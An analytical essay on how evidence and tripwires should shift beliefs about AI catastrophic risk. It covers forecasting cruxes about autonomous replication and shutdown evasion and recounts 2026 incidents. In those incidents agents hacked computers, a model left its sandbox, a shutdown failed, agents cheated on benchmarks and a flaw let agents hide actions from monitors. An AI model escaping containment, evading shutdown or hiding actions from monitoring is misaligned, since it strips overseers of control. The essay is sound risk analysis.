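Bayes' theorem shows how much protection a side assumption can give. Suppose the concerned person's 20% consists of a 10% chance that AI is dangerous and does not hide the sign, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and does. With the probabilities used above, the absence of the sign has this effect:

| Possibility | Chance that the sign appears | Before | After no sign |
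|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, does not hide | 60% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Dangerous, hides | 25% | 10% | 9.9% |
| Safe | 20% | 80% | 84.8% |

The concerned person can now say that AI, if it is dangerous, is probably hiding the danger, since the probability of this has risen from 50% to 65%. But the total probability that AI is dangerous has fallen from 20% to 15%, and the person could stay at 20% only by ignoring the evidence. The same applies to a sceptic who explains away a sign that did appear.

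### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Even good evidence may not lead people to act. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event will make it clear to everyone that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, is close.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which a room filled with smoke while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. The alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

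Eliezer Yudkowsky expected many signs that advanced AI was approaching, but none that everyone would accept as a warning. One reason is that experts often think an invention is far away until shortly before it arrives. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he and his brother flew. Experts say "fifty years" about as often when an invention is near as when it is far, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and their saying it is weak evidence either way.

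The other reason is that an impressive feat can reflect both progress in AI and a task that was easier than people thought. The first feats machines achieve tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned a little about progress in AI but more about how easy chess was for a machine. Similarly, the Fudan replication tests showed partly that agents had improved and partly that copying is easy after so much preparation.

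The historical examples are weaker evidence than they look. A reader commenting on the essay compared an invention to rolling a 1 on a 20-sided die. Just before the successful roll, a rational player still expects to need 20 more rolls. Wright's estimate may therefore have been reasonable when he made it, and forecasts chosen because the event soon followed will always look foolish. Such forecasts still fail as warnings, because the forecaster, like the player, doesn't know that the event is about to happen.

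Later events have supported the argument about ambiguity. Yudkowsky listed the signs that leading researchers said would convince them, including AI that seemed clever in conversation. Years later, another commenter wrote that ChatGPT seemed clever in conversation and asked whether it was therefore AGI, so for that reader at least, the sign had appeared without settling the question.

Yudkowsky's conclusion that there will never be an alarm is too strong, because an alarm is partly a convention. Another commenter pointed out that people leave a building when the bell rings because they have practised since childhood. A government or company could likewise agree on a fairly arbitrary event and rehearse its response. Yudkowsky objected that nobody had proposed a convincing event and that the next person to propose one would choose something different. That is an obstacle to worldwide agreement,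 but one company or a few governments could act without the rest of the world. Tripwires are an attempt to create such a convention. They can concern a particular danger, so people can use them without knowing when AGI will arrive.

Even if a warning alarms everyone, they might keep racing to build AGI if they have strong reasons to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race, in which the loser gets almost nothing. A limited disaster makes the players think the danger is greater, but it barely changes their decision to race, and players who think they are more likely to win than their rival may even speed up. In the model, the disaster helps only if it leads to new rules that change what the players gain or lose, such as legal liability. This result depends on the assumed payoffs, and a real disaster might change those by itself, for example by frightening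 customers away. But it shows why a tripwire needs a prepared response even if everyone agrees on what it means.

### What would make a tripwire informative

Even a tripwire that meets Karnofsky's criteria is informative about the size of the risk only if it describes something much more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one and people can tell whether it has happened.

Both sides therefore have to agree on the wording in advance. If "replicates without assistance" can mean two things, each side can pick the meaning that suits it after seeing the results, as the argument over the Fudan tests showed. The wording should also include a deadline, because without one the absence of the event never counts as evidence.

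The observation should be of an agent copying itself unprompted, because an obedient agent would copy itself when instructed whether or not AI agents pose a catastrophic risk. Even a prompt that only hints at the behaviour brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

The number of trials matters more than it might seem to. Suppose an agent makes an unauthorised copy of itself in 3% of runs in a dangerous world and 1% in a safe one, and that testers carry out 300 independent runs. If the public hears only that it happened at least once, it has learned almost nothing, because the chance of that is 95% even in a safe world. The likelihood ratio is about 1.05. If the testers report that it happened in 9 runs out of 300, the ratio is

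3⁹ × (0.97 / 0.99)²⁹¹ ≈ 52.

If it happened in 3 runs, the ratio is about 1 to 16, which is good evidence for the safe world. Striking incidents are reported in the news without a count of the uneventful runs, so they are usually closer to the first case.

A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan comes closer to what is needed, because it measures how often agents cheat in 25 fixed scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. The uncertainty in the 0.8% figure depends on the number of runs. One case of cheating in 125 independent runs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 4.4%, so Astra might be no better than Opus. Ten cases in 1,250 would lower that upper limit to about 1.5%.

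Finally, both sides should write down beforehand how likely they think the event is in each world. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI experts who had been confident that AGI was far away to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers. Both sides here would benefit from a similar question about what they would be surprised to see an agent do, or fail to do, by a given date. If they give an event the same probability in both worlds, they should look for a different event.

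## What sceptics and concerned experts said in advance would change their minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk propose events that might happen by 2030, estimate how likely each one was, and say what they would believe about the risk if it happened. Psychologists call this method adversarial collaboration, because opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and in a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025).

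### The participants and their estimates

Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, and the other two were experts in a relevant field. In an earlier tournament, all of them had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

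The project lasted eight weeks. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. From about 250 ideas for possible cruxes, the organisers chose 33 for participants to spend about ten minutes each forecasting, and four to spend about an hour each on.

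The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even the concerned group's change had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart, since each could summarise the other's best arguments well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the earlier tournament also did not materially change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

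The two groups agreed more about the distant future, so much of their dispute is about how soon the danger will come. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic saw a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make life miserable for most people. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

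### Value of information

To find the best cruxes, the researchers ranked the events by value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a smaller one. This depends on both how likely an event is and how much it would change the person's view, so even one that would transform it ranks low if it will almost certainly never happen.

In their example, an imaginary forecaster called Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can replicate itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%. If it does not, she has to lower it to 15.7%, so that the weighted average stays at 20% (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7%).

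The researchers score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. If Alice moves from an old estimate p to a new estimate q, and the new one is right, her score can be expected to improve by

q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

With logarithms to base 10, the improvement is 0.00797 if the sign appears and 0.00267 if it does not. The value of information is the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

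0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045.

This number is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers compare it with the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For Alice, that certainty would be worth 0.217, so the sign is worth about 2% as much. A question with that score would have ranked near the top for the real concerned participants.

### Value of discrimination

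A question can be informative to two people without reducing their disagreement, so the second measure, value of discrimination, compares how much they disagree now with how much they can expect to disagree once they know the answer. The researchers call a question a convergent crux if the disagreement is expected to shrink and a divergent crux if it is expected to grow. Because people often also disagree about how likely the event in question is, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise.

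### The question about replication and shutdown

The best convergent crux was whether METR, or a project with similar aims, will conclude by 31 December 2030 that state-of-the-art AI models can do three things:

- **Devise effective strategies for autonomous replication.** They can make detailed plans, which could actually be carried out, for duplicating themselves without direct human intervention.
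- **Acquire resources effectively.** They can independently obtain the physical, digital or other resources they need to operate and replicate.
- **Evade deactivation "in the wild".** They can successfully resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment.

The models must show these abilities in real-world conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. The project that runs the tests sets the standard for "effective". If several projects disagree, a panel of experts tries to determine the majority view.

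| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 after a "yes" | 1.0% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 after a "no" | 0.10% | 22.8% |

Individual sceptics put the chance of a "yes" anywhere from 0.0001% to 25%, and concerned participants from 3% to 60%.

A "yes" would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten. For the concerned group, which started at 25%, a "yes" would apparently change nothing, while a "no" would lower the estimate. One person could not consistently hold both views, but the researchers calculated each median separately, and the middle person differs from row to row. An appendix gives the median change after a "yes" as a rise from 0.1% to 0.25% for sceptics and from 22.9% to 30.5% for the concerned. The sceptics' estimate rises in both sets of figures, but by different amounts.

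This question was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. That count includes a ten-minute version of the question with slightly different wording. The next most common, whether an AI will write and release better AI software without asking permission, was the strongest for only seven pairs.

The researchers illustrate the effect with the pair who had the median score, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael (both aliases).

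| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| After a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| After a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise probability of a "yes" is 22%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, learning the answer should reduce the pair's disagreement by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5. The researchers calculated the 5% on the logarithmic scale. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives 21.7 points, so the disagreement would narrow by about one point with either method.

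A "yes" would drive Blake and Yael further apart. They can expect to converge only because a "no" is more likely, and after a "no" Yael would worry less. The same is true of the groups as a whole.

### Why the best question closes so little of the gap

One reason is that the question will have an answer by the end of 2030, but the catastrophe could come at any time until 2100. Much of what matters may happen in the seventy years between.

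The sceptics' low initial estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise that estimate to 1%, because their possible future estimates, weighted by probability, have to average 0.1%.

If Blake had agreed with Yael that a "yes" was 31.5% likely, the expected gap between them after learning the answer would have been 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7 points, the same as before. All the expected narrowing therefore comes from their disagreement about whether the event will happen. Two people who agree on its probability may both learn a lot from the answer, but they cannot expect it to narrow the gap between them.

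Alex Lawsen, who commented on a draft, suggested to the researchers that people may imagine different events when they consider the same "yes" answer. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture an agent that holds out against a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory result that barely meets the criteria. A sceptic with the alias James wrote that the three abilities might exist only in a "Yes, but only barely" form, and that a "yes" would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Blake thought the question was largely about whether evaluators could pressure a model into the behaviour, and would have given a "far, far lower" probability to a model doing these things unprompted in the wild.

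Other sceptics took a "yes" much more seriously. It would have raised Gus's estimate from 0.5% to 5% and Kim's from 0.02% to 5%. Kim thought that even if most advanced AI were well behaved, a single mistake or malicious person might release a self-copying AI that nobody could find.

The concerned participants disagreed about whether a "yes" should raise or lower their estimates. Five would have raised theirs by 5 to 20 percentage points, in some cases because a "yes" would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. But a participant called Ume would have cut theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a capable AI with bad goals would hide such abilities from its testers, so one that revealed them was probably well behaved. Others thought a "yes" would show that evaluators were doing their job, or would prompt governments to act. These arguments are reasonable, but they mean that people who fear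 AI can disagree about whether a triggered tripwire is bad news.

### Other cruxes and red flags

The researchers call an event a "red flag" if it would greatly increase someone's estimate of the risk, however unlikely the event is. The table gives median forecasts for several of the other questions, all with deadlines around the start of 2030. For comparison, the sceptics began at 0.1% and the concerned experts at 25%.

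| Event | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2% | 20% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
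| A developer disables a costly AI after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | 30% | 30% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |

The sceptics' biggest red flag was a pair of disasters. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion in damage within three days. The second, within three years of the first, would have to kill 100,000 or do $10 billion in damage. The sceptics thought this so unlikely that it had little value of information. It would also make a poor tripwire, since it would go off only after a very large number of people had died or suffered losses.

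Among the events with a 2030 deadline, each group would learn most from its own peers changing their minds. The researchers think participants assumed that if people whose reasoning they trust had become more or less worried, there must be new evidence behind the change. They doubt that participants were simply conforming. Participants did not trust the other side in the same way. The median sceptic would not have reacted if the alignment researchers had halved their estimates. Gus explained that they "seem to think very differently to me". Whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates was therefore the strongest divergent crux, because only the concerned would respond to the answer. This suggests that statements by well-known experts are unlikely to settle the dispute, whichever side they support.

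Laboratory demonstrations were the evidence least likely to change minds. The researchers asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing sub-goals that help with almost any aim, such as gaining resources. The concerned experts put the chance at 65% and the sceptics at 14%, but learning the answer would not have changed the view of the median person in either group. Ume thought such behaviour was not very difficult to demonstrate, and another participant objected that everything depended on who judged the examples. So before the staged experiments of 2024 to 2026, both groups had said that results of roughly this kind would not change their minds.

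A developer disabling an AI system that seeks power is the event in the table that has come closest to happening. The system must have cost at least $10 million to develop, and seeking power includes hacking and getting round attempts to restrict the system. OpenAI's suspension of its long-task model in July 2026, after the model had left a sandbox, might count. A judge would have to decide whether suspending internal use amounts to disabling the model, and would need to know how much the model cost to develop. Even if the event had clearly happened, the median sceptic's estimate would have moved only to 0.2%.

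### How far to trust these forecasts

With only 11 people in each group, chance could have produced many of the rankings. The researchers tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the real ones. The concerned group's top few questions usually stayed near the top. Most of the sceptics' ranking was noise, although their top question, whether superforecasters would change their minds, was fairly stable.

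The participants do not represent either side as a whole. The organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap between them is weak evidence about opinion in general. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, paid for the project, and its staff recommended or approved many of the concerned participants. Its researchers, or a similar group, would also decide which evaluators count for the METR question. This does not show that anyone distorted the results, but a sceptic might reasonably want more independent judges.

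Some answers changed considerably when people thought for longer. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said the two disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour considering the same event, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The concerned group's median chance of a "yes" on the METR question was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the longer one.

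People may also react differently than they predicted. Concerned participants often predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered those estimates during the project because politicians had started to take notice. This is the most serious limitation of using such forecasts to settle an argument, since they were meant to predict such reactions.

The two sides' forecasting records also don't settle which of them to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 short-term questions from the earlier tournament that had answers by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Accuracy over three years may also be a poor guide to accuracy over eighty.

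### Would the answer be "yes" today?

In December 2026, the answer to the METR question is still "no", although models have probably met part of it.

The first criterion is easier to meet than it sounds, because it requires only a workable plan for replication, not a surviving copy. The agents in Palisade's 2026 tests went beyond planning by breaking into machines and starting working copies of a model.

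The evidence on resources is mixed. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power in the AI Security Institute's simplified tests. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence because it involved real computers, but the agents did not use them to keep themselves running.

Nobody has shown that models meet the third criterion. The models that resisted shutdown in Palisade's 2025 experiments did so on a computer the researchers controlled, and the experiments are better evidence that models will try to interfere with a shutdown than that they can survive one. No evaluator has concluded that models have all three abilities in realistic conditions.

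The wording of the third criterion might still let an evaluator apply an easier version and announce a "yes" before the deadline that sceptics would reject. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary distinguished this version from one that is much harder than the other criteria. The reader thought that meeting the harder version would take a team of human engineers for a leading model built to run on specialised hardware. One sceptic, Eve, had already warned that safety organisations have strong incentives to find that a model technically qualifies.

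One criterion has arguably been met and another partly met, with four years left, so someone who gave a "yes" a 1% chance in 2023 should probably give it a much higher one now. But even if the median sceptic now thought a "yes" was 30% likely, and kept the same conditional forecasts, their estimate of the risk would be only 0.3 × 1.0% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 0.37%. That is nearly four times the original figure but still far below 20%.

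### What others committed to in print

Few well-known writers have given probabilities like these, but some have published claims that later events could count against. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, while people remain in control. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

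The forecasting prediction is the better test because anyone can run a contest and count the errors, whereas the persuasion prediction is harder to score because people disagree about what someone's interests are. Neither concerns escape or replication. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to keep AI away from important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. On that view, an escaped agent that security staff soon catch looks like an ordinary security failure. An agent that earned people's trust over a long period and then used its position to resist them would be much stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

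Later in 2025, they and the *AI 2027* team published a list of points on which they agreed. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. One point of agreement was that AI with fully human-like general abilities would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future. This makes it clearer what would disprove the sceptical position, but the test depends on how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it, so no incident in a sandbox could show that it had been met.

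Among the concerned experts, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubted that even a real escape attempt would persuade an AI company to stop. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), he imagines a company whose models do most of its research. One of them responds to an ordinary request by trying to hack the company's data centre. A safeguard catches it, and the model tries again when staff repeat the request.

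Shlegeris thinks this would be strong evidence that the model was dangerous, but he expects colleagues who want to keep using the model to explain the evidence away. They could point out that the behaviour disappears when someone rewords the request, say that the model was imitating stories about AI from its training, or argue that stopping would let competitors get ahead. The shutdown experiments showed that the first two explanations are sometimes correct, so the company would have to test them by trying many versions of the request and checking whether the model still attempts to escape. During these tests, the suspect model would still be doing most of the company's research.

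## How opinions and decisions moved after the incidents of 2026

Shlegeris expected that if an AI company caught a model trying to escape, the company would find reasons to keep using it. OpenAI stopped some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and stopped again in September. By 12 September, less than two months after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, the heads of rival AI companies were publicly agreeing that development should slow down.

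Reactions like these can reflect a change in how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, in which policy they support, or only in what they do. A homeowner who buys a smoke alarm after a fire next door may be doing so because of a letter from their insurer, without thinking a fire at home is any more likely than before. A company can pause training without raising its estimate of the risk, and a forecaster who doubles their estimate may not act on it.

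### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI said in a statement on 18 August that, right after the attack, it stopped running its most advanced models on research computers for any work that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the largest run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold.

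| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons OpenAI gave | The Hugging Face attack, Astra's hacking ability and rapid internal progress | A research model's escape on 20 September |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models |
| How long it lasted | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | 11 days, until 1 October |
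| When OpenAI gave details | 18 August | Late September |

The second pause followed a smaller incident, in which a research model that was supposed to be offline contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

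The fault was in OpenAI's own system, so the model did not evade shutdown. However, the company had announced in August that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. This tripwire went off as intended, but the response came hours late.

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access for training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, and that by the time of the announcement it had told more than 100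 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Shlegeris's prediction was partly wrong. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and it abandoned the model that escaped in September in favour of a new training run. However, he had imagined a model that did most of its company's research. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind the July attack, so the company lost much less by giving it up.

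The pauses were also short, at two weeks and 11 days, which together make 25 days, or about 7% of a year. OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical for hacking on 1 September and announced the same day that its safeguards were good enough for release. It launched the model two days later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The monitoring that OpenAI added may turn out to be a larger burden than the pauses, because for as long as it runs, it uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

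Outsiders had trouble judging the first pause. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that online commenters asked what public evidence showed that OpenAI had finished its security work. Some suspected the pause was marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also found it difficult to say whether the new measures were adequate before OpenAI published its full report. The suspicion is hard to rule out for the August pause, for which OpenAI gave several reasons at once. It is less plausible for September, because OpenAI had to admit an embarrassing failure of its own shutdown system to explain the pause.

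OpenAI also changed what it measures. It adapted the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July attack to test whether a model would attack the surrounding computers instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence that Astra is less inclined to attack, although a model may recognise a test modelled on a famous incident.

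### The staff letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 in early August. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

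*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools the signatories asked for as something to have ready in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down, so an employee who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could sign as a precaution. The letter is therefore good evidence that staff widely shared a policy view, but weak evidence that the incidents had changed it, because nobody had asked the same people to sign in June. The letter was about AI that speeds up its own development, which many signatories had been watching at work for months.

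OpenAI's public statements give a better before-and-after comparison, because they come from the same company over seven weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes OpenAI's endorsement of the letter, which said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that "we may have to pace" development so that society could prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he also said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On 26 August, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents. By 12 September, Altman had written that "we need to pace the frontier".

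This is a clear change in policy view, from seeing the need as in the distant future to seeing it as present now. It may also reflect a higher estimate of the risk, but neither Altman nor the company gave a figure.

### Amodei's call and the replies

Anthropic moved further from its earlier position than OpenAI did. In February, it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. On 19 August, after OpenAI had announced its first pause, Anthropic still said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some advanced training.

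In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He warned that people might lose control of models able to improve themselves, and cited the agents that had carried out cyberattacks on their own. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace.

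The AI leaders who replied to Amodei endorsed different things. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* quotes their replies. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no specific commitment. Altman made the only promise that an outsider could check, which was to give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed towards the right path, but said that details remained to be settled, and connected it with his company's own proposal for an industry standards body.

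These men could have signed up without raising their estimates of the risk. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They seem to have changed their minds about when to act and whether rivals would join in. If each company would slow down only when the others did, one public commitment could lead to several more without any new evidence about AI. That would also explain why the replies came within hours.

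In November, Amodei turned the call into legislative proposals: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by making them too expensive for smaller competitors. The charge has some merit, because established companies can afford compliance staff and a rule that slows everybody protects whoever is ahead. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for the slowdown had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit, a predictable risk when competitors agree to do less. But a waiting period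 after a much stronger model would mostly restrict the few companies able to build one, including Anthropic. The charge also concerns motive, and Amodei could be right about the danger even if he stood to gain from the rules.

Some staff at AI companies thought their employers were acting too slowly on safety. In the week of Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving because AI companies were putting competition ahead of safety.

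### Governments

Governments mostly responded by investigating who was responsible and whether anyone had broken the law. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other states' attorneys general also made requests of the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The US Senate also opened an investigation. In the autumn, the Israeli news site ynet reported that the companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, and that pressure for binding rules was growing in Washington and Brussels.

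By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over the tests in which these agents did their damage, because the AI Act exempts research. If they are right, the Act applies to a model only once customers can use it.

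The timing of the Commission's action is hard to interpret. Its powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers took effect on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but legislators had set that date long before. The same attack a year earlier might have alarmed the same officials just as much but led to no action, because the Commission did not yet have those powers.

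The White House's actions on AI may reveal little about its beliefs. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily told the administration in August that it was delaying Astra. Officials later discussed guardrails with China, but Trump was still calling warnings of AI catastrophe a hoax in September.

### METR's October review

Anthropic publishes something close to a running estimate of risk, in words instead of numbers. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" but noted that the evidence might still support "very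 low".

The incidents do not explain that increase, because the August report covers only the period up to 15 July, before OpenAI's disclosure and before Anthropic discovered its own cases. Anthropic knew about the incidents when it later assessed Claude Opus 5.5, and it kept the rating at "low". But two neighbouring words are a coarse measure, so a small change in the estimate might not show.

METR reviewed the August rating in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It was able to compare the rating with earlier work because it had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and carried out a pilot assessment of four developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Its researchers had also read the transcripts of the Hugging Face agents, the worst of the incidents, and did not conclude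 that catastrophe was near. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July.

They agreed with the rating, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. In one published episode, listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, agents ran without monitoring or restrictions and had access to sensitive resources.

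A judgment that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited goes out of date as models improve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would attempt serious sabotage and a 1% chance that an attempt would succeed. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1%. If a later model is equally likely to attempt sabotage but has a 20% chance of succeeding, the risk is 2%, twenty times as high. To bring it back to 0.1%, the developer would have to cut the chance of an attempt to 0.5% and be able to show that it had done so. METR criticized Anthropic for not yet being able to show this.

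Anthropic has released stronger models since July, and the verdict may not apply to them. Better safeguards could keep the second number down even as the models become more skilled. But on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found a flaw during a pilot review earlier in the year that would have let agents at OpenAI hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

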